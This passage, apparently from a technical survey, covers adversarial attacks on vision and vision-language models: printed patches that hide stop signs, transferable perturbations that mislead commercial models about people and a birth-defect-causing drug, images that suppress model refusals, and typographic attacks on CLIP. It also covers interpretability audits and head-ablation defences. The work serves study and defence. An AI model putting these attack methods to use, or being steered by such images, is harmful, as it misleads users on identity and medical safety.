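The robust accuracy of these models gives another reason for doubt. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on untouched pictures rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The researchers cite this to show that the network's lower capacity does not fully explain the vulnerability. It also suggests that overlap in the last layer is not what makes these classifiers so easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may interfere too, but the paper has only preliminary results on those. The researchers conclude only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

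The two explanations are compatible, since a pattern might be fragile because of the way a network stores it. If superposition mattered most, an evaluator could use the last layer's weights to predict, before running an attack, which classes it would disturb. Correlations of 0.16 or 0.34 are too weak to make such predictions much use, so for now the evaluator still has to run the attack.

### Printed patches

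Instead of changing every pixel slightly, an attacker can print a patch that changes one small area as much as necessary. The usual targets are object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and give each box a confidence. To hide an object, the attacker looks for the patch p that makes this average as small as possible:

E[ c(A(x, p, t)) ]

A(x, p, t) is the scene x with the patch p pasted onto the object after a random change t to the patch's size, angle and lighting. c is the detector's highest confidence that the object is there, and E is the average over many scenes and random changes. The attacker updates the patch using gradients backpropagated through the detector and the pasting step. Without the random changes, the patch might work on one photograph but fail when the camera moves.

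Eykholt and colleagues tried this on a real Stop sign in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Outdoors, the YOLO v2 detector missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames when a printed poster covered it and in 63.5% when it had only stickers on it. A car that films the sign as it approaches may need to recognise it in only a few frames, so we can't infer from these rates how often the car would fail to stop. YOLO v2 is also old, so an evaluator would have to repeat the attack on the detector actually in use.

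### Altered pictures for vision-language models

Most people who use a vision-language model can't see its weights, and neither can most attackers. In 2026 Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed how far an attacker can get with open models alone. They took a source picture and a target picture and used PGD on several public CLIP models to find the altered image x that maximises

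Σ cos( f(x), f(target) )

The sum runs over the CLIP models, f(x) is a model's encoding of the image, and cos measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. Each pixel value had to stay within 8/255 of its value in the source image. The researchers then gave the altered image to commercial models whose weights they had never seen.

In one test they used photographs of ten celebrities and altered each one to resemble each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures. They asked four models who was in them:

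| Model | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The first column of results is stronger evidence than the second, because the second also counts a model as failing when it names nobody. The researchers left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people, but fooled both in other tests. When the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement, five of six models called it safe in pregnancy every time. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning.

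The drug picture needed a limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, because the models could read the name on the box. Visible text also made a news article about an arrest harder to attack. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of the article did not make any model name the wrong person, and the attack worked only when the researchers altered the whole screenshot, including the text. Even then, when asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline and named the right one. Zhang and colleagues also concede that an attentive viewer can see some of their changes. However, an attacker could try many versions in private and publish only one that worked.

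Making a model misjudge what is in a picture is easier than making it repeat a particular sentence. Liu and Lao almost never got a model to produce the attacker's exact phrase. But in 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues got four open models to produce a chosen sentence in about 90% of attempts (*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*). They had white-box access and optimised the faint change directly, without using a separate image as Liu and Lao did.

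Wang and colleagues first tried ordinary PGD on one of the models, LLaVA, and it failed. They suspected that the projection was disrupting the search, which is already harder than for a single label because each word of the sentence depends on the words before it. They therefore wrote each pixel value as

x = low + σ(z) · (high − low)

where low and high are the limits for that pixel and σ(z) always lies between 0 and 1. They could then change z freely without ever breaking the limit, and they used an optimiser that averages gradients over many steps. With the same method they also made images that stopped models from refusing harmful requests.

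The two success rates are not directly comparable. Liu and Lao's task was harder, since each of their images had to work on several models and many questions. Still, PGD's failure on LLaVA would have been poor evidence that the model was safe, because a better search with the same access succeeded.

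## Finding the image features behind a wrong label

PGD can show that a classifier is easy to fool, but people can seldom work out why from the noise it adds to a picture. To predict errors on ordinary photographs, a tester has to find a feature people can name, such as a watermark or a type of background, that the classifier uses as evidence for a label. If a classifier relies on a watermark to recognise horses, it should miss horses in pictures without the watermark and label watermarked pictures of other things as horses. The tester can check both predictions by editing a few pictures.

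### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a classifier much like this. They compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. Both recognised horses well. The researchers then computed attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score for a label among the pixels so that

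Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

where f(x) is the score and Rₚ is the share of pixel p. LRP starts at the output and works back through the layers, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and got two thirds of its input from one unit and a third from another, LRP gives them 4 and 2.

The neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher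 vector classifier's classification changed from "car" to "horse". They call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, measures how similar the heatmaps are and estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. With four well-separated groups, for example, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in upright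 pictures and the other in wide pictures. A person still had to look at each group to say what its members had in common.

SpRAy also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. It picked out a group of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps highlighted the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the edges of other pictures, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

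A heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relied on, but not which feature of that part. If the horse's flank is bright on the heatmap, the classifier may be using its colour, its outline or the texture of its coat. Heatmaps also can't reveal a weakness to a feature that appears in none of the tester's pictures. Barez and colleagues also warned that some attribution maps are unreliable.

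### Testing for a concept chosen in advance

A tester who already suspects something specific can look for it directly. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test for source tags, the tester collects pictures with tags and pictures without, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart from the activations at one layer. The direction v that separates the two groups is the concept vector. For each horse picture x, the tester then computes

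S(x) = ∇ₕ f(h(x)) · v

where h(x) is the activation vector at that layer and f is the score for "horse". If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly in the "tag" direction would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of horse pictures for which this happens. If it happens for 90 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.9. The tester compares that with the scores for directions fitted to random groups of pictures, which can also be high by chance.

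Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that TCAV measures whether the model uses a concept, which a linear probe can't do. But TCAV only covers the concepts the tester thought to list. Someone auditing the aeroplane classifier would probably have tried "sky" and "runway" before "padding". The measurement also relies on a gradient, so the tester should add or remove a real tag to confirm the result.

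### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation doesn't require a list of concepts. The tester picks a unit, starts from random noise and uses the gradient to adjust the image so that it activates the unit as strongly as possible. If the result is full of wheels, the unit probably detects wheels. The tester can instead look at the real photographs that activate the unit most. Dreyer and colleagues prefer real photographs because synthetic images often look unlike anything in the training data.

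Linking a single unit to an error of the whole model is harder. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tried this on a classifier in which they had planted faults. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer, one at a time, and visualised the ten neurons whose doubling most increased the wrong label's score. These images were less helpful to people trying to identify the faults than images made to maximise the wrong label's score directly. The researchers suggest that networks usually recognise a feature through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the ten images showed things unrelated to the fault.

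### Searching a network by meaning

A large network has too many neurons for anyone to inspect them all. SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, makes them searchable with the help of a second model similar to CLIP. For each neuron, it collects the pictures that activate the neuron most and crops them to the relevant part. The second model, F, encodes the crops, and SemanticLens averages the results:

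θₖ = (1/n) Σ F(x)

Here θₖ stands for the meaning of neuron k, and the sum runs over its n crops. About 30 crops were enough for a stable average. To search for a concept, the tester types a word and ranks the neurons by

cos(θ_query, θₖ) − cos(θ_empty, θₖ)

The second term subtracts how well the neuron matches an empty description. Without it, the score would favour neurons that match any text. When the researchers searched an index of neurons in ResNet50v2, a standard ImageNet classifier, for "watermark", they found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance.

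To audit the class "ox", the researchers listed features that should count, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and features that should not, such as palm trees. They scored each neuron against both lists and used a method related to LRP to measure how much the neuron contributed to the "ox" score. A person then inspected the important neurons that matched neither list, a step that can reveal features nobody had listed. Several important neurons responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many of the training photographs showed farmers working with oxen, so the classifier had learned to associate the surroundings with the animal.

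The researchers therefore predicted that a scene with these features would look like an ox to the classifier even without an ox. They tested this on generated pictures and measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a random photograph of an ox gets a higher "ox" score than a random generated picture without one. The AUC was above 0.98 when the pictures had only one of the three features, but fell to 0.91 when they showed a person pulling a cart under palm trees. "Ox" was among the classifier's top five labels in more than half of the pictures with all three features. These results support the prediction only in part. The background clearly raises the "ox" score, but a photograph of a real ox still gets a higher score about nine times out of ten, and a label in the top five isn't necessarily the one the classifier ranks first.

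The audit found some reliance on background or irrelevant features in each of 26 other classes, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". A tester would need to check each of these in the same way before counting it as a fault. The audit works less well on networks such as the older VGG-16, whose neurons respond to several unrelated things. Because another model does the labelling, its mistakes can end up in the audit.

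Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 image classifier that distinguishes melanoma from other marks on the skin. It treated reddish skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer because these responded to such features. When they added a red tint to pictures without melanoma, the model's accuracy on those pictures still fell by more than 20%. Other neurons probably carried the same information, so a tester shouldn't assume that a list of suspicious neurons is complete. Retraining the model on pictures with artificial plasters, rulers and tints worked much better than removing neurons.

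### Features from sparse autoencoders

One response to neurons with mixed meanings is to replace them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this at every layer of three vision transformers, including CLIP. For each input, its autoencoders keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero, rather than penalizing large entries. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand, using the images and patches that activated each feature most. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than ordinary neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to name, since many responded to abstract things such as the gap between two objects.

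To find out which features lead to a label, the researchers estimate the importance of each link between a feature u and a later feature d:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

m is the score for the label compared with the average score, and u′ is the median value of u across the data. Suppose u is 3 above its median, each extra unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each extra unit of d adds 0.2 to the score. The link is then worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Working backwards from the label and keeping only the strongest links gives a small diagram that a person can read. For a picture of a freight car, it showed that the "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti.

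Graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet, so a classifier can mistake a painted wall for a freight car. The researchers removed the graffiti feature and one misleading feature for each of six other classes. The average AUC for telling real members of a class from pictures with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.848. An existing method that analyses all the training pictures in each class reached an AUC of 0.917. The result is impressive because the researchers needed only one picture per class to find the feature. However, earlier work had already reported that these seven classes had misleading features, and finding such features would be harder in an audit of a thousand classes without any hints.

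In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) argue that separate autoencoders for each layer miss how a representation builds up through the network. Their cross-layer transcoders rebuild the output of each MLP in CLIP from sparse features at that layer and all earlier ones. The rebuilt outputs captured roughly 85% to 95% of the variance on average, with larger errors in the middle layers. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 layers recovered the original accuracy. So far, these results show which layers matter for an answer, but not which visible feature caused a mistake.

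### From generated patches to a traffic light on a bee

Instead of inspecting the network piece by piece, a tester can search for a feature that causes a particular error. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, adapted the printed-patch attack so that its results would be easier to understand. An ordinary patch attack changes pixels freely and usually produces a jumble. They changed the latents of an image generator called BigGAN, which are the internal numbers from which it draws a picture. The attack could therefore produce only the kinds of shapes and textures that the generator can draw. It looks for the change δ to the latents that minimises

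E[ L(A(x, δ, t, l), target) ] + R

E, A, x and t mean the same as for printed patches, and l is a random place to paste the patch. L is the loss for the wrong label the tester wants, and R penalises fine, noisy patterns. The tester can add terms to R that make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class. Without them, a search for a patch that produces the label "fly" might result in a picture of a fly.

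The researchers used the basic version, without those extra terms, to find out what would make a ResNet50 mistake a bee for a fly. The generated patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network labels a bee as a fly when there are colourful balls in the picture. But the patches may also have contained faint patterns that people don't notice, and those could have caused the error. So the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light, a real object with coloured circles, into a picture of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

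That confirms the error for one picture but doesn't give a success rate. The paper shows the six of 50 bee pictures on which the pasted object raised the "fly" score most, and the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural objects for the attack. A tester could measure the rate by pasting the same traffic light into new bee pictures and counting how many the network classifies as flies. An unrelated object of the same size would be a useful control, because anything pasted over a bee hides part of it.

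Feature visualisation would probably have missed this error. When the researchers made images to maximise the "fly" score alone, they saw little that resembled a traffic light. Bees and flies share most of their features, and a search that starts from pictures of bees can find what else in the image changes the label from "bee" to "fly".

### Searching for natural patches automatically

Someone still had to look at the patches and think of a traffic light. In their red-teaming paper, Casper and colleagues automated this step with a method called SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings). An embedding here is the list of activations that an image produces in the second-to-last layer of the network under test. SNAFUE works as follows:

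1. It generates ten patches that cause the chosen error, using BigGAN as before.
2. It computes embeddings for these patches and for 265,457 natural images.
3. It finds the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to those of the generated patches. Successful patches count for more, and so do activations that are similar across all ten. It leaves out any image for which the network already ranks the target among its top ten labels.
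4. It pastes each of the 300 images at random places in 50 source pictures and keeps the ten that most increase confidence in the target.

A person then looks for a common theme in the ten images. In one search, the images that made the network mistake photocopiers for printers were pictures of cats. In another, images of young children made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training data.

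The researchers define the success rate as the share of pictures that the network gives the target label with the patch, minus the share without it. If the network labels 2% of photocopier pictures as printers normally and 40% with a cat pasted in, the success rate is 38%. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they attacked a ResNet-18, targeting the five classes it most often confused with that class. The 5,000 searches produced 50,000 natural patches. Of these patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached 50% in 963 of the searches. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those reached 50%.

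SNAFUE's patches were thus less effective than pasting in part of the target. But "printer" is an unsurprising answer for a picture that contains part of a printer. SNAFUE is more useful for finding objects that nobody would expect to affect the label. In all but one of the 5,000 searches, it found a natural patch that fooled the network on at least one picture, though one success among 50 pictures is weak evidence of how often the error will occur.

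The attack is rarely reliable between classes that have little in common. The researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, because clothing often appears with people and a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half the pictures, although the generated patches usually did. Natural patches may rarely be able to cause such errors, or SNAFUE may be poor at finding the ones that can. In separate tests with planted faults, neither SNAFUE nor any other single method helped people identify the fault more than half the time on average.

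### Using two heatmaps to flag missed defects

Explanation maps can also help with errors that nobody has predicted. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check individual decisions by networks that inspect industrial parts. A network can be very confident when it passes a defective part, so instead of relying on confidence, the method checks whether two kinds of heatmap disagree. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of a late layer by their gradients, and its heatmap depends on whether it is computed for the label "defect" or "no defect". FullGrad combines gradients from all layers and gives nearly the same heatmap for both labels, usually highlighting anything that stands out from the background.

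When the network passes a part, the researchers turn the heatmaps into black-and-white regions and compute

ΔIoU = IoU(defect map, FullGrad map) − IoU(no-defect map, FullGrad map)

IoU is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the network has missed a scratch, FullGrad and the "defect" map should both highlight it, which makes ΔIoU large. The method flags the part for inspection if ΔIoU is above 0.2. A stronger version first alters the picture with two small gradient steps towards "defect" to make faint scratches stand out more.

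Their main test set, from Kolektor SDD2, has 110 defective parts and 894 good ones. They tested a plain VGG16 network and one with an added attention module:

| Network and check | Defective parts passed | Good parts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no check | 19 | 887 |
| Plain, flag if confidence is below 95% | 17 | 874 |
| Plain, heatmap check | 9 | 823 |
| Plain, stronger heatmap check | 2 | 419 |
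| With attention, no check | 14 | 881 |
| With attention, heatmap check | 4 | 763 |
| With attention, stronger heatmap check | 0 | 250 |

The paper bases its claim of 100% recall, meaning that the system catches every defect, on the last row, but the calculation leaves out flagged parts. The network found 96 of the 110 defects and the check flagged the other 14, so the system catches all 110 only if an inspector recognises each flagged defect. The inspector would have to examine 645 parts, 631 of them good, to find those 14. Flagging the same share of parts at random would have caught about ten of the 14.

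The plain network's results don't support the conclusion Dong and colleagues draw from them, that confidence is no use for finding such errors. The confidence check flagged 13 good parts while catching two defects, or 6.5 false alarms per defect caught. The ordinary heatmap check flagged 64 while catching ten, or 6.4 per defect. A fair comparison would raise the confidence threshold until both checks flagged the same number of parts. The perfect score also rests on a small sample. With no misses among 110 defects, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.7%, by the same calculation that gave a limit of about 1% for 300 clean tests.

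## Tracing errors caused by written words in images

The word "Goose" written across the photograph of a cat is clearly what misleads CLIP. An evaluator still has to find out how the word in a few image patches affects the final label, and whether blocking that effect inside the network corrects the answer. Researchers have traced this error through the network down to individual attention heads.

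### How CLIP's reading came to light

CLIP was trained to match pictures to captions, and it learned to read without anyone setting out to teach it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. Radford also suggested attacking it with written words.

OpenAI's researchers studied what activates CLIP's neurons, using feature visualisation and the real pictures that activate each neuron most. Some neurons are multimodal, meaning they respond to the same idea in several forms. The "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. Another neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank by putting dollar signs on the picture.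 If a written symbol and an object activate the same neuron, later layers that use only that neuron's output cannot distinguish them.

Words written on an image can outweigh the pictured object in a model's classification. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note could also be enough to make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. OpenAI named these typographic attacks.

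Single neurons explained only part of CLIP's behaviour. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a "San Francisco" neuron and suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons. They also studied a convolutional version of CLIP, which lacks the class token and patches described earlier. The neurons they found may explain why CLIP can treat a written word like the object it names, but researchers still had to find out how information about the word moves through the transformer versions.

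### Finding the heads that look at text

Hufe and colleagues had found with probes that CLIP starts to represent the written word mainly in the second half of the network. To narrow the search, they compared the probes' accuracy before and after each part of a layer. Accuracy consistently rose after the attention steps and tended to fall after the MLP steps. This fits the transformer's design, in which only attention can move information from the image patches to the class token. They therefore looked for the cause only among the attention heads.

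To rank the heads, they took 10,000 photographs that contained little text and added a word at the bottom of each, so that they knew which patches it covered. They then gave each head a typographic attention score:

T = Σₓ [ Σₜ m(t) Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

Here Aₜ(x) is the attention that the class token gives to patch t of picture x, and m(t) is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 if it doesn't. The outer sum runs over all the pictures. Suppose in one picture a head gives 0.40 of the class token's attention to the class token itself, 0.45 to the text and 0.15 to the other patches. The picture then adds 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 to the head's score. If the text covers two of 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly across the patches would add about 0.14.

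In the smallest model, ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers containing them.

The top-scoring head in ViT-B gives more attention to the patches when a picture contains added text, wherever the text is, and otherwise leaves more of it on the class token. It therefore does more than attend to the bottom of every picture, which could in principle earn a high score because the added words were always there. The amount of attention on the patches is enough to separate captioned pictures from originals with an AUC of 0.887. The AUC falls short of 1.0 partly because the head also reacted to watermarks and copyright tags in the originals. Unlike the linear classifier with the perfect score, the head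 seems to respond to writing in general.

### Removing heads one at a time

A head that attends to text doesn't necessarily cause errors, so the researchers tested heads by removing them, starting with the highest-scoring one. Their method, Dyslexify, replaces what a head adds to the class token with zeros, without changing what it adds to the patches. It keeps the head out only if this improves accuracy on captioned pictures. The search ends when accuracy on ordinary pictures is 1 percentage point below its original level, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

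For example, suppose a model correctly labels 80% of ordinary pictures and 50% of captioned ones. Removing the top-ranked head changes these to 79.8% and 54%, so the head stays out. Also removing the second head lowers accuracy on captioned pictures to 53.9%, so that head goes back in. Removing the third head would lower accuracy on ordinary pictures to 78.9%, so the search stops.

Dyslexify removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with and without added words. It also includes a much simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues tried, which uses an ordinary text detector to find the text and then blurs it before CLIP processes the picture.

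| CLIP model | Heads removed | Captioned, original model | Captioned, heads removed | Captioned, text blurred instead | Change on ordinary pictures from removing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 points |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 |
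| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 |

The gain was largest for ViT-G, at 22.06 points. The repair also helped against attacks that the search had not used. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on three other image collections, mostly of objects with sticky notes on them. Outside ImageNet-100, accuracy on ordinary pictures sometimes fell by more than the 1-point tolerance. ViT-L lost 1.74 points at identifying aircraft models and 1.17 at recognising dishes of food.

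Blurring did better for every model, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than about 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues argue that blurring requires running a text detector on every picture and doesn't help explain the model, while Dyslexify requires no extra computation once the heads are removed. Someone who only wants correct labels may well prefer blurring.

The added words lowered ViT-G's score by 36.5 points. Dyslexify recovered 22.1 of those points by removing heads, while blurring the words recovered 32.9. The words also hide parts of the object, but that can't explain most of what Dyslexify failed to recover, because blurring leaves those parts hidden too. Some of the words' influence must still reach the answer by routes other than the removed heads.

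### A model for skin cancer

Hufe and colleagues also attacked WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions, by writing a wrong diagnosis on the picture. This reduced accuracy on one set of melanoma photographs from 84.1% to 62.1%. The researchers then repeated the search for heads using skin photographs. Removing the heads they found raised accuracy to 81.4% on the photographs with writing and slightly, to 84.4%, on those without.

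The repair was weaker on HAM10k, a dataset with seven possible diagnoses. The writing cut accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and Dyslexify raised it only to 24.4%. Accuracy also does not distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm, so a clinic would need to know how often the writing makes the model call a malignant lesion benign.

### Turning the word's influence up and down

Removing heads might weaken typographic attacks just because it disturbs the network. The α test described earlier helps to rule this out, because it changes how much the chosen heads take from the picture without removing them. Hufe and colleagues replaced each head's attention pattern for the class token with

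A^α = [ α, (1 − α) · A* / ‖A*‖ ]

As before, α is the class token's attention to itself. A* is the original attention to the patches, and ‖A*‖ is its total. The formula keeps the proportions between the patches and changes only their combined share. In the earlier example, the text patches had 0.45 and the other patches 0.15. Setting α to 0.8 leaves 0.20 for all the patches, so the text patches get 0.15 and the others 0.05. Setting α to 0 gives the text patches 0.75.

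As the researchers raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the attack weakened. A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but it contradicts the formula and the main text. General damage to the network would be a poor explanation for why the same heads make the attack stronger when they take in more of the picture, although it might explain why an attack stops working.

Changing other heads might work just as well. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, using heads selected by their own method. For each of five CLIP models, they drew 20 random sets of late heads of the same size and set α to 1 in those instead. The average change in accuracy on pictures with misleading text ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across the models. The selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best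 random draw on every model, though by only 0.2 points on the largest. Random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, far more than the selected heads did.

### What a head passes on

Dyslexify ranks heads only by their typographic attention score, which counts attention weights but leaves out what a head extracts from each patch. Liu and colleagues object that a head may pay a lot of attention to a patch of text but pass on something other than the word.

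Liu and colleagues account for both factors in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They choose a random direction u in the space of a head's outputs and compute Vⱼ = vⱼ · u, which is how much of u the head extracts at patch j. The head's total output in that direction is F = Σⱼ Aⱼ Vⱼ. If sⱼ is the raw attention score for patch j, before softmax turns the scores into shares, then

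∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

This is positive when more attention to patch j would increase the output. Suppose two heads both give 0.9 of their attention to the text and 0.1 to the rest of the picture, so a ranking by attention would treat them as equal. The first extracts a value of 2 everywhere, so F is 2 wherever the head attends, and the result for the text is 0.9 × (2 − 2) = 0. The second extracts 3 from the text and 1 from the rest, so F is 2.8 and the result for the text is 0.9 × (3 − 2.8) = 0.18.

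The researchers average the positive results over the text patches, do the same for the other patches, and compute

score = text / (text + other)

A score of 0.5 means no preference for text. The method averages each head's score over many random directions, 16 for each dimension of the head's output, and sets α to 1 in heads that score at least one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. It needs no class labels and took between 7.5 and 45.7 seconds per model on 1,280 images, while Dyslexify took more than an hour for ViT-B using the whole training set.

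Their mathematical argument for using random directions is that, with enough draws, at least one will probably align with the concept of text. If each direction had a 1% chance of aligning, 459 draws would give a 99% chance of at least one match. But the method averages over all the directions, so a single match hardly affects the score. The argument therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works.

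Muting only four heads in ViT-H still raised accuracy on RTA-100, one of the attack sets Hufe and colleagues used, from 53.4% to 66.5% without any loss on ordinary pictures. Muting 15 heads raised RTA-100 accuracy to 76.3%.

### Reading heads without labelled pictures

The label-free method replaces random directions with learned features. Liu and colleagues train a sparse dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a separate encoder for each head, so each feature belongs to one head. They then take the pictures that activate a feature most and compute the average CLIP similarity between them, which they call the clarity score. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because it activates on product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little else in common. The method mutes heads whose features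 have unusually low clarity.

The table shows average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. Disentangling and PAINT consist of photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. Defense-Prefix is an older method that trains an extra token, which is placed before each class name.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
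| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify, published results | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |

The clarity score's largest gain was on Disentangling, where it raised ViT-H's accuracy from 39.4% to 86.2%, a gain of 46.9 points before rounding. That set has fewer than 200 pictures, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. On ordinary pictures, the method lowered accuracy by 1 point on average and by 3.3 points for the largest model, although the abstract gives the loss as up to 1%.

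Random directions did slightly better than the clarity score on RTA-100 and PAINT, so the extra work of training a dictionary does not clearly improve accuracy. The results on Disentangling are harder to compare because the undefended models scored about 51% in the random-directions paper and 45.6% in the clarity-score paper.

These results favour the newer methods over Dyslexify, but they don't show whether Dyslexify did worse because it ranks heads by attention. Dyslexify also measures the effect of removing each head, so it will usually restore a head that attends to text without passing on the word. A poor ranking does harm mainly by ending the search early, because the search stops after ten heads without an improvement. Liu and colleagues compared several of their own scores with the effect of muting each head alone, but they didn't include a ranking by attention. Even the clarity score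 had a rank correlation with those effects of only 0.71 on ViT-B and 0.40 on ViT-H.

The newer scores also have limitations. The text-attribution score ranked ViT-B's heads almost the same way for scrambled letters as for real words, with a correlation of 0.98, so it detects the appearance of writing whether or not the writing is readable. The clarity score stopped predicting which heads mattered in ViT-H when the pictures used for scoring all carried one of the same five words. CLIP rates pictures with the same word on them as similar, so the error under investigation had corrupted the measurement. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, fixed the problem.

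Different heads also seem to respond to different words. In ViT-B, one head's features responded to the word "cauliflower" on a neon sign beside a boar but not to "pot" on a sticker attached to a melon. An attacker who knew which heads a defence had muted could look for lettering that still affects the model through the other heads. Hufe and colleagues did not test this, arguing that gradients can't be used to choose a written word. But an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions without gradients.

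### Larger vision-language models

Many vision-language models pass every patch to a language model instead of relying on a class token, so a written word can reach the language model even if no head copies it to the class token. Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the selected heads to zero in these models and tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text.

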